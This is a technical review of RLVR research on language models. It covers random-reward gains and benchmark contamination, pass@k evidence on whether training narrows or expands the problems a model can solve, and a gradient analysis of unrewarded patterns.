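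| Clipping lowers entropy but doesn't cause the gains, which depend on how strong the model is | Gains appear with or without clipping, including in strong models from other families | Switch clipping off and try other strong models |

### Does the gain need clipping?

Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the training code, enlarged each update to cover the whole batch, or shrank the batch to fit one update. The last two methods work because clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code reasoning that occurred with clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose with clipping but stayed roughly constant without it.

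This supports the clipping explanation, but less clearly than it first appears. The runs with adjusted batch sizes made one-eighth as many updates, which could by itself explain why so little changed. The runs with clipping deleted from the code avoid that problem, but they were very unstable, and some random seeds still reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

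The four runs with different reward odds are not enough by themselves to rule out luck. Suppose a pattern's share of the outputs has no average tendency to rise or fall, and random updates move it until the pattern appears in all of the outputs or none. The chance that it ends up in all of them then equals its starting share, so a pattern at 65% would take over in about two runs out of three without any systematic push. If accuracy simply followed the share of code reasoning, the chance that all four runs would improve by luck is about 0.65⁴, or 18%.

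The run that rewarded 0.1% of rollouts is also hard to explain by clipping. About 98% of its groups contain no reward and produce no update. In the formula of Shao and colleagues, the push from clipping is proportional to the average advantage across rollouts, with those that are not positive counted as zero. That average is more than a hundred times smaller when 0.1% of rollouts are rewarded than when 50% are. The optimiser rescales gradients and would make up part of the difference, but the similarity of the final gains is still surprising.

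### Does the model remember the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, neither model reproduced the missing part of any problem.

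This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw much of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by retrieving those answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which they call RandomCalculation. The model's answers would rarely match the correct ones to the last decimal, so the true reward depended on how close they were.

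With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

The memorisation explanation passes this test. The clipping explanation could pass it too, because amplifying the model's common habits would not help on RandomCalculation if none of those habits improved its answers there. Wu and colleagues use the same clipping arithmetic, arguing that clipping favours memorised answers because they consist of very likely tokens. They therefore disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about what clipping amplifies.

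Shao and colleagues' results also suggest prior exposure to the test problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the gains from all other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each test has 30 problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

But stored answers can't be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change. When they retold the same problems as a different story, however, the model stopped writing code. It may have learned a procedure that familiar wording triggers, which would make both explanations partly right.

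*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation mechanism inside the network and identifies layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion partly assumes the conclusion, because a model can also start answering correctly by switching to code.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when its prompt uses the official chat template, a fixed format for dialogue. When the baseline is the untrained model's best score without the template, much of the apparent improvement turns out to be adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern and compare scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Shao and colleagues themselves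 found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score substantially.

### Is the clipping bias too small to matter?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts.

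They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From this they calculated that, for typical settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because it compares the sizes of the two parts but ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in random directions and mostly cancels over time, whereas a consistent bias accumulates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 290, updates if it always pointed the same way. The real correction may be smaller or less consistent, but the calculation doesn't establish that it is negligible.

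Chen and colleagues found that, under random rewards, token entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Random advantages don't depend on a token's probability, so the first-order covariance rule predicts no change in entropy on average. The changes they measured must therefore come from clipping and second-order effects.

Random updates can raise entropy, as an example with two tokens shows. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 nats. A random update that is equally likely to raise or lower the first token's logit by 0.5 changes the entropy to 0.14 or 0.28, for an average of 0.21. If both tokens start at 0.5, either change lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.66. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised version of the GRPO update. With two tokens, noise raises entropy on average if the likelier one has a probability above 0.824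 and lowers it otherwise. Language models usually give one token a very high probability, so noise alone can raise their entropy.

Clipping counteracts this by limiting how much an unlikely token's probability can rise. Park and colleagues found a related effect with true rewards. In three matched runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper clipping limit improved pass@32 and left average accuracy about the same.

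If clipping makes entropy fall where it would otherwise rise, it concentrates probability on likely outputs, as Shao and colleagues say. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is much stronger against the next claim, that this concentration causes the gain in accuracy. In their runs, accuracy could rise whether entropy was rising or falling. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on harder competition problems, accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

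They also report gains in two stronger models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B made early gains on competition problems.

These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out memorisation. QwQ-32B comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-Math, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B were exposed to MATH-500 in training.

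Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models suffer less from wrongly assigned rewards. If n of 16 rollouts are correct, a true reward gives the correct ones a combined advantage of n(16 − n)/16, before division by the standard deviation. They calculate that a random reward loses an average of n(16 − n)/16, which is the whole advantage. A random reward therefore doesn't favour correct outputs on average, however strong the model is. The random variation shrinks as n moves from 8 towards 16, so the calculation can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but it can't explain why accuracy rises.

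### When a common pattern grows without being rewarded

None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. But a common pattern can become much more common even when the reward is unrelated to it, as code reasoning did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This growth depends on several conditions.

Random rewards can amplify a pattern, such as writing Python, only if the training prompts elicit it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts are mathematics problems. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model barely improves on MATH and gets worse on AMC, another competition benchmark. Random rewards can only act on outputs that the policy samples, and a model is unlikely to write Python in an ordinary conversation.

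Amplification also requires that the policy be free to move away from its starting point. The *Spurious Rewards* runs had no KL penalty, which would have pulled the share of code back towards its starting value. They also used several updates per batch, and clipping has no effect when there is only one. Random variation between runs may still have contributed to the growth in the share of code.

Growth in a common pattern also doesn't guarantee better answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty verifiers and summarise the theory with a simple quantity:

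J = 1 − (share of wrong answers the verifier accepts) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

A coin-flip reward accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, so J is zero, and the theory predicts drift without learning. In experiments on code generation, the model learned nothing when J was zero. Drift can still raise accuracy, but only if it happens to amplify a useful pattern.

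The growth in code reasoning may not last when the reward is informative. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code reasoning also increased sharply at first, but gradually declined as its plain-language answers became more accurate.

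## Whether training narrows the set of problems a model can solve

When training makes a model stop using a pattern such as code reasoning, the model may no longer solve the problems it could solve only with that pattern. Average accuracy can fail to show such losses, so researchers look for them by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, at large k. Many have found that a base model, given enough attempts, solves more problems than the model trained from it.

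Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, an effect they call sharpening. Others argue that it can also build new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

### How the curves cross

On a hypothetical test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the base model solves an easy problem in 50% of its attempts and a hard one in 2%. After training, these rates are 95% and 0%.

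| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far ahead on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the fourth. Extra attempts barely help the trained model, because it almost always solves the easy problems and never solves the hard ones. The base model gains much more from them, since a 2% chance of success per attempt makes at least one success nearly certain over 256 attempts.

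On a single problem the curves can't cross, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p for every k. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions only across a set of problems. So if the curves really cross, training must have made at least one problem harder for the model.

The crossing doesn't show how much harder the hard problems became for the trained model. Even if the trained model solved them in 0.1% of its attempts, the base model would overtake it at the fourth attempt and lead by 99.7% to 61.3% at 256 attempts. But by 4,096 attempts, the trained model would reach 99.2%.

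### Evidence from large numbers of samples

Yue and colleagues made this crossing central to the debate. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained by GRPO. They included two more models known for strong results on AIME 2024, one of them trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They drew 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets. They also tested models for code and visual problems.

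The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

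| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came after step 150, when accuracy was rising mainly on the training problems. The narrowing in this run therefore looks at least partly like overfitting to a small set.

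Their results for six algorithms are less uniform than their summary, in which base models consistently win at large k. On MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The model trained with Reinforce++ was slightly ahead on all three problem sets. The margins are too small to show that coverage grew, but they show that training can improve accuracy without reducing coverage much.

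Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that a model gives a text a high probability. They took 16 answers from the trained model to each of two AIME problems. The perplexity of these answers was low, in the range of the base model's own more probable answers. They concluded that the base model could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained one.

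Two problems are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a decisive step that the model is very unlikely to produce. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%, but it makes the whole answer a million times less likely.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether lower entropy explains the lost coverage. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. On one competition set, this required raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This makes sense, because a higher temperature doesn't change how the model ranks tokens, so it can't restore a preference that training has reversed.

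### Problems lost and problems gained

A change in average pass@k combines the problems a model gained with those it lost. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the two separately. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles, and recorded which correct answers the base model and the trained model produced.

| Trained model | Both reached | Gained by training | Lost by training |
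| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

(Wu and colleagues speak of lost "completions", but the categories for mathematics add up to 1,547, the number of problems in their six mathematics tests. The counts are problems, not different solutions to one problem.)

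Every model in the table lost more problems than it gained. Sampling noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain 23 against 16. The losses are small compared with what the models kept. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the problems its base model could solve, and the two 14B models lost about 1%.

Wu and colleagues also found that token entropy can rise while final answers become less varied. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, token entropy rose from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.29 in its DAPO-trained version, while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. In ProRL's first model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Other trained models had lower entropy on both measures.

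Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in answer entropy as a collapse onto fewer solutions. Much of the fall may instead reflect fewer mistakes, because each problem has one correct answer and the DAPO model's average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. The counts of lost problems are better evidence of narrowing.

### Why hard problems can lose out

In groups of eight rollouts, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a mix of right and wrong answers in 99% of groups, while a problem it solves 2% of the time does so in only 15%. Only mixed groups produce an update, so most updates come from easier problems.

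Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe how those updates can harm the hard problems. If training updates the model on output y to problem x, the log-probability of an output y′ to another problem x′ changes by about

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A(x, y) × K

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. K is positive if the same change in parameters makes both outputs more probable. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less probable, even if y′ is correct. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

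One study trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on about 40,000 problems. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. In the final comparison, the models trained with GRPO had lower coverage than their base models in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Coverage rose in the other two, which were the 7B Qwen model on AIME 2024 and the Llama model on Minerva.

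During training, correct answers that the base model had written became less probable, and larger drops in their probability correlated with larger losses in pass@128. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that interference causes the loss of coverage. But an old correct answer also becomes less probable when the model switches to a different correct answer to the same problem, which does not reduce coverage. The correlation supports their explanation but does not distinguish interference from this kind of switching.

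The Minerva results are a clearer example. At the start of training, reasoning in plain language was more accurate than reasoning in code on the training problems but less accurate on Minerva. During training, the model gradually stopped using code on both, and its performance on problems suited to code dropped. As the theory of pattern selection predicts, the model shifted to the pattern with the higher success rate, but only the success rate on the training problems mattered.

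Nguyen and colleagues also found that the trained models' answers became increasingly probable under the base model. Accuracy improved on problems where the base model had already given correct answers a relatively high probability, and fell on problems where correct answers had started out less probable. They call this a winner-take-all effect between problems, which is distinct from the competition between correct solutions to one problem.

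Kim and colleagues sorted problems into groups by how often the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had solved them in 256 attempts. Of the 78 test problems it had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved to a higher group after RLVR. Most of the 18 problems it had solved only one to four times stayed in the same group, and three dropped to zero correct attempts.

The hardest problems benefited much less from training than the others, but the data don't establish Kim and colleagues' claim that training sacrifices them. Three of the 18 hardest problems fell to zero successes. A problem with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of producing no success in another 256 attempts, so resampling an unchanged model would be expected to move two or three of the 18 to zero. Overall pass@256 barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%.

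### What distillation adds

Distillation trains a model to imitate answers written by another, usually stronger, model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k, while that of the version trained by reinforcement learning did not. They concluded that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns.

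Kim and colleagues asked whether the benefit of distillation comes from the teacher's style of reasoning or from its knowledge. To try to pass on reasoning patterns without new knowledge, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on QwQ-32B's answers, using only problems that the smaller model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model matched the distilled model's pass@k at larger k. After distillation, the success rate fell to zero on seven of the 18 hardest problems the base model could solve, more than resampling would explain.

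The public version of the same small model, distilled from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers, solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more within 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation increases coverage only when it adds new knowledge. However, their own distilled model learned from at most 30,000 answers, so the difference between the two distilled models could also come from the amount of training data.

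Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same dataset for DAPO and for supervised training on worked solutions. Across six benchmarks in total, supervised training gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. They attribute the difference to the training objective, but the two runs also gave the model different information. Supervised training showed it solutions it hadn't written, whereas DAPO only scored the model's own solutions.

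Another experiment by Kim and colleagues counts against the simplest form of the sharpening view. They trained the 1.5B base model to imitate its own correct answers, and test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it to imitate correct answers from the RLVR-trained model raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to that model's own 74.8%. So the RLVR-trained model's correct answers must differ from the base model's typical correct answers in some way that helps on new problems. Kim and colleagues say that the base model couldn't produce such answers at all, but the result is equally consistent with the base model producing them rarely.

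### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k at large k. On AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right number within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

One result from Nguyen and colleagues looks very much like the product of guessing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved AIME 2025 problems in 0.32% of single attempts, but it solved 48% of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved 25% with the same number of attempts. The model may have lost some real ability, but its guesses may also have become less random.

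Yue and colleagues read the models' answers to check whether correct ones came from lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 questions with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. The trained model had valid reasoning for 23 of its 25. On a filtered version of AIME 2024, valid reasoning appeared in five of six clear cases from the base model and four of six from the trained one. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all of the base models' successes, although there were very few AIME cases. Base models also overtook trained ones on coding problems, where the tests are much harder to pass by luck.

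CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before it, are both correct. Wu and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues proposed the metric in 2025 and found that RLVR looks better under it and more strongly encourages correct reasoning. Under this metric, the crossing in the earlier example of easy and hard problems could disappear completely. If all the base model's successes on the hard problems were lucky guesses, its score would approach 50% but never overtake the trained model's. The metric depends on judging the reasoning reliably, though, and at large k even occasionally accepting wrong reasoning can make many problems count as solved.

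Limits on answer length can distort the comparison as well. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning. He split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the token limit
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

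When token limits were tight, most of the change came from trained models finishing more of their answers. On physics problems where trained models had an advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and their starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering more reliably.

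Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up as new abilities when he resampled or read the answers. Eight attempts are far too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem, so this test is likely to overcount new abilities. It still found very few, which is good evidence that they are rare in this kind of model.

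### Unlikely or impossible

In the strict sense, a model can't solve a problem only if it has zero probability of producing a solution. RLVR almost never changes whether a problem is solvable in this sense, because a softmax policy rarely assigns any output a probability of zero.

In practice, a model can solve a problem only if it produces the solution within a feasible number of attempts. If it fails 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. Wu and colleagues therefore use the term "empirical support" for the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concerns the fraction of problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computation.

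Small changes in token probabilities can push a long solution below such a threshold. If a solution depends on 20 decisive tokens and training lowers the probability of each by a fifth, the whole solution becomes about 87 times less likely. A success rate of 2% would fall to about 0.02%, and the expected number of attempts would rise from 50 to more than 4,000. The solution would still be possible, and further training could in principle make it more likely again, but RLVR would rarely sample it.

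Sampling settings can make a solution impossible to draw even when the model gives it a positive probability. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p value of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 99%, this setting removes all the others, so a solution that needs one of those tokens can't appear. Training usually makes the leading tokens more probable, so the same setting may remove more tokens when sampling from a trained model than from its base model.

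### Cases where training solved new problems

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities comes from Liu, Diao and colleagues, who introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in 2025. They argue that much longer training lets a model solve problems that its base model fails on even with extensive sampling. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the ProRL team attributes the narrowing in other studies to short training and to base models that had specialised too much in pretraining. ProRL trains a distilled 1.5B model using GRPO with a KL penalty, looser clipping, selective sampling of problems, and regular resets of the reference model.

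Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested the ProRL models with many more attempts per problem. On a few kinds of puzzle, including a dice task and colouring graphs with 20 points, the trained model solved problems that the base model practically never solved. But overall it lost more problems than it gained, as the table of gains and losses shows. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 83.3%.

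Wu and colleagues give two explanations for the gains. The base model could often carry out the individual steps of a puzzle but rarely combined them correctly, and training made the right combination more common. In other cases, it had failed mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. Learning to combine steps is closer to a new skill than learning the format, which raises coverage without adding any ability to reason.

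Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied that second case in a system where they controlled the pretraining data and could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol and received a reward only for the right final symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

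Given 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems and none at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts by merging rules into valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. It began using these shortcuts more often after about 5,000 training steps, and at around 12,500 they became more common than the single rules.

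They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Supervised training first taught the model to remove one logic gate at a time. It solved 39 of 40 problems that this method could finish within the token limit but very few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels with 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. In 7 of 9 cases, the model also applied a shortcut that training had never required.

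This is the strongest evidence here that RLVR can do more than repeat complete solutions that the base model already sampled. An important limit is that the token budget created the difficulty. With a larger budget, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one rule at a time, and part of the gain would count as finishing by Yang's definition. The shortcut was new, but Abdulsalam and colleagues say the model built it from ingredients that pretraining had supplied.

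Other recent claims are based on fewer attempts per problem. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained by reinforcement learning did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16, and presents this as evidence that training did more than sharpen the model. But sharpening alone could produce the same result. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 70%, two attempts succeed 91% of the time, while 16 attempts by the base model succeed 56% of the time.

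*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows why larger samples matter. It identifies 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

### Which training conditions go with which outcome

Narrowing is most common when a model trains for a long time on one kind of problem that the base model already solves fairly often. Wu and colleagues followed a distilled 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO. On olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, coverage rose slightly at some early checkpoints before it fell.

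Some reported narrowings are too small to mean much. *What Broke & Why* describes a crossing in Qwen3-14B, where pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

Longer training doesn't always narrow coverage. In the string-rewriting experiment, the gains on hard problems came late because the model first had to become good at the single rules. The effect of longer training may depend on whether the model still needs new methods to earn more reward. In that experiment, a fifth of the training problems were one step too long for the token limit and another fifth were two steps too long, so the model could earn more reward only by finding shorter methods. When a model can already solve most training problems, further training mainly makes it repeat the solutions it has.

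The effect also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K improved. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's output distribution. A mid-pretraining checkpoint has more left to learn, and pass@32 is a modest test of coverage, so these gains don't contradict the losses that others found at k in the hundreds. OLMo-2-0425-1B fits the same pattern. Its base model was one of the weakest in Wu and colleagues' counts, and it gained the largest share of new problems, although it lost slightly more than it gained.

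Reinforcement learning may expand the set of problems a model can solve more on tasks that involve searching for information than in pure mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts with up to five rounds of search each. In one category of questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning gained five problems and lost one, while the agent trained by supervised learning gained three and lost seven. The reinforcement learning agent neither gained nor lost coverage on MATH-500, which wasn't part of its training. These differences are small, but new search results give an agent information that its base model lacked, which a mathematics problem doesn't.

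The details of the algorithm have less predictable effects. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, even though the penalty should hold the policy near the base model. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@128. But they could run only 220 steps with 32 rollouts, and a shorter run would probably have lost less coverage anyway. Objectives that give rare successes more weight also seem to help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method solved three problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO model solved, and that coverage improved most reliably without overtraining.

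Whether training can produce a new method also depends on how the base model learned that method's parts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often string-shortening steps appeared in pretraining and how often they followed one another. Models that had seen long chains of these steps developed shortcuts earlier and used more of them. A control model saw shortening steps just as often overall, but with fewer in a row, and did not develop shortcuts to the same extent.

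## What the gradient does to a pattern that earns nothing

The string-shortening steps in the experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues spread because they earned reward, but much of what a model writes earns no reward. It may open each answer with "To solve this problem, we", restate the question or remark on who might be grading it, even though it would succeed just as often without these patterns. A model with two branches is enough to work out what training does to them. This model and the figures calculated from it are derived from the policy-gradient formula, not taken from a published study.

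### Two branches

On a given prompt, the policy first uses the pattern with probability h or leaves it out with probability 1 − h. It then solves the problem with probability c₁ if it used the pattern and c₂ if it didn't. The average reward is

J = h c₁ + (1 − h) c₂

A logit z controls the first choice, through h = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Raising z slightly raises h by h(1 − h) times as much, so the gradient on the pattern's logit is

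dJ/dz = h(1 − h)(c₁ − c₂)

The difference in success rates sets the direction of change, and h(1 − h) affects only its speed. If the two rates are equal, the gradient is zero at every h, so the pattern stays at its current frequency, whether it appears in 80% of outputs or 1%.

GRPO reinforces a useless opening phrase when it appears in a successful rollout, but penalises it when it appears in a failed one. In 100 rollouts with h = 0.8 and a success rate of 0.3 with or without the phrase, the phrase appears in 80 rollouts, of which 24 succeed and 56 fail. Relative to the average reward of 0.3, each success pushes the phrase up by 0.7 and each failure pushes it down by 0.3. The total upward push of 24 × 0.7 = 16.8 cancels the total downward push of 56 × 0.3 = 16.8.

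The two sides balance only on average. In a real batch, the pattern may by chance appear in more than its share of the successes, which raises its probability slightly. The reward does not pull it back, because the average gradient is also zero at the new value of h. This sampling noise is a separate effect that does not favor common patterns on average.

A pattern can also stop helping partway through training. If it helps at first, it may grow from 20% of outputs to 80%. Once the model succeeds equally often without it, the gradient on the pattern vanishes and its share stays at 80%. So a useless pattern in a trained model may be left over from a stage of training when it helped, rather than already common in the base model.

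Equal success has to hold for each prompt, not just across a dataset. Suppose a model uses a phrase in 90% of its answers to an easy problem and 10% of its answers to a hard one. It solves the easy problem 80% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time, with or without the phrase. Over both problems, answers with the phrase succeed 74% of the time and answers without it 26%. Yet the expected gradient is zero, because the phrase makes no difference on either problem. A researcher who compared only the two overall rates would wrongly conclude that training rewards the phrase.

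### Why two correct outputs don't stay level

In the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, the more probable of two correct outputs gains probability faster because the gradient multiplies each output's positive advantage by its probability. With a neutral pattern, the model succeeds at the average rate whether it uses the pattern or not. Both choices therefore have an advantage of exactly zero, and the product is zero however probable either choice is.

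The difference becomes clear if each combination of pattern and result has its own logit. With h = 0.8 and a success rate of 0.3, there are four outputs:

| Output | Starting probability |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, with the pattern | 0.24 |
| Correct, without it | 0.06 |
| Wrong, with the pattern | 0.56 |
| Wrong, without it | 0.14 |

In this single softmax, the pattern's total share dips by less than a percentage point, then climbs to 92% when accuracy reaches 90% and to almost 99% when accuracy reaches 99%. In the two-branch model with equal success rates, the share stays at 80% throughout. The single softmax has no logit for the pattern itself, so a failure with the pattern doesn't count against a success with it.

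An opening phrase fits the two-branch model better, because a language model writes it before solving the problem, with the same token probabilities whether the answer turns out right or wrong. A feature that appears only in the final answer, such as a habitual way of colouring a graph, is closer to the single softmax.

The zero result also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model opens its answers in three ways. Opening A appears in 60% of them, and B and C in 20% each. A and B both lead to success half the time, but C leads to a method that works only 10% of the time. Average accuracy is 42%, so A and B are both above average, and A's lead over B grows although A is no better. By the time C has fallen to 1%, the ratio of A to B has risen from 3:1 to about 10:1. A common pattern can therefore become more common relative to an equally good one while training removes a worse one.

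### How practice turns a head start into an advantage

So far, the success rates have stayed fixed. In practice, training also raises them, and it may raise them faster in the branch that the model uses more often.

Suppose each branch has a separate success logit, so that nothing the model learns in one carries over to the other. The gradient on the success logit is h c₁(1 − c₁) for the branch with the pattern and (1 − h) c₂(1 − c₂) for the branch without it. With h = 0.8 and both rates at 0.3, the first updates are in proportion to

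0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 with the pattern
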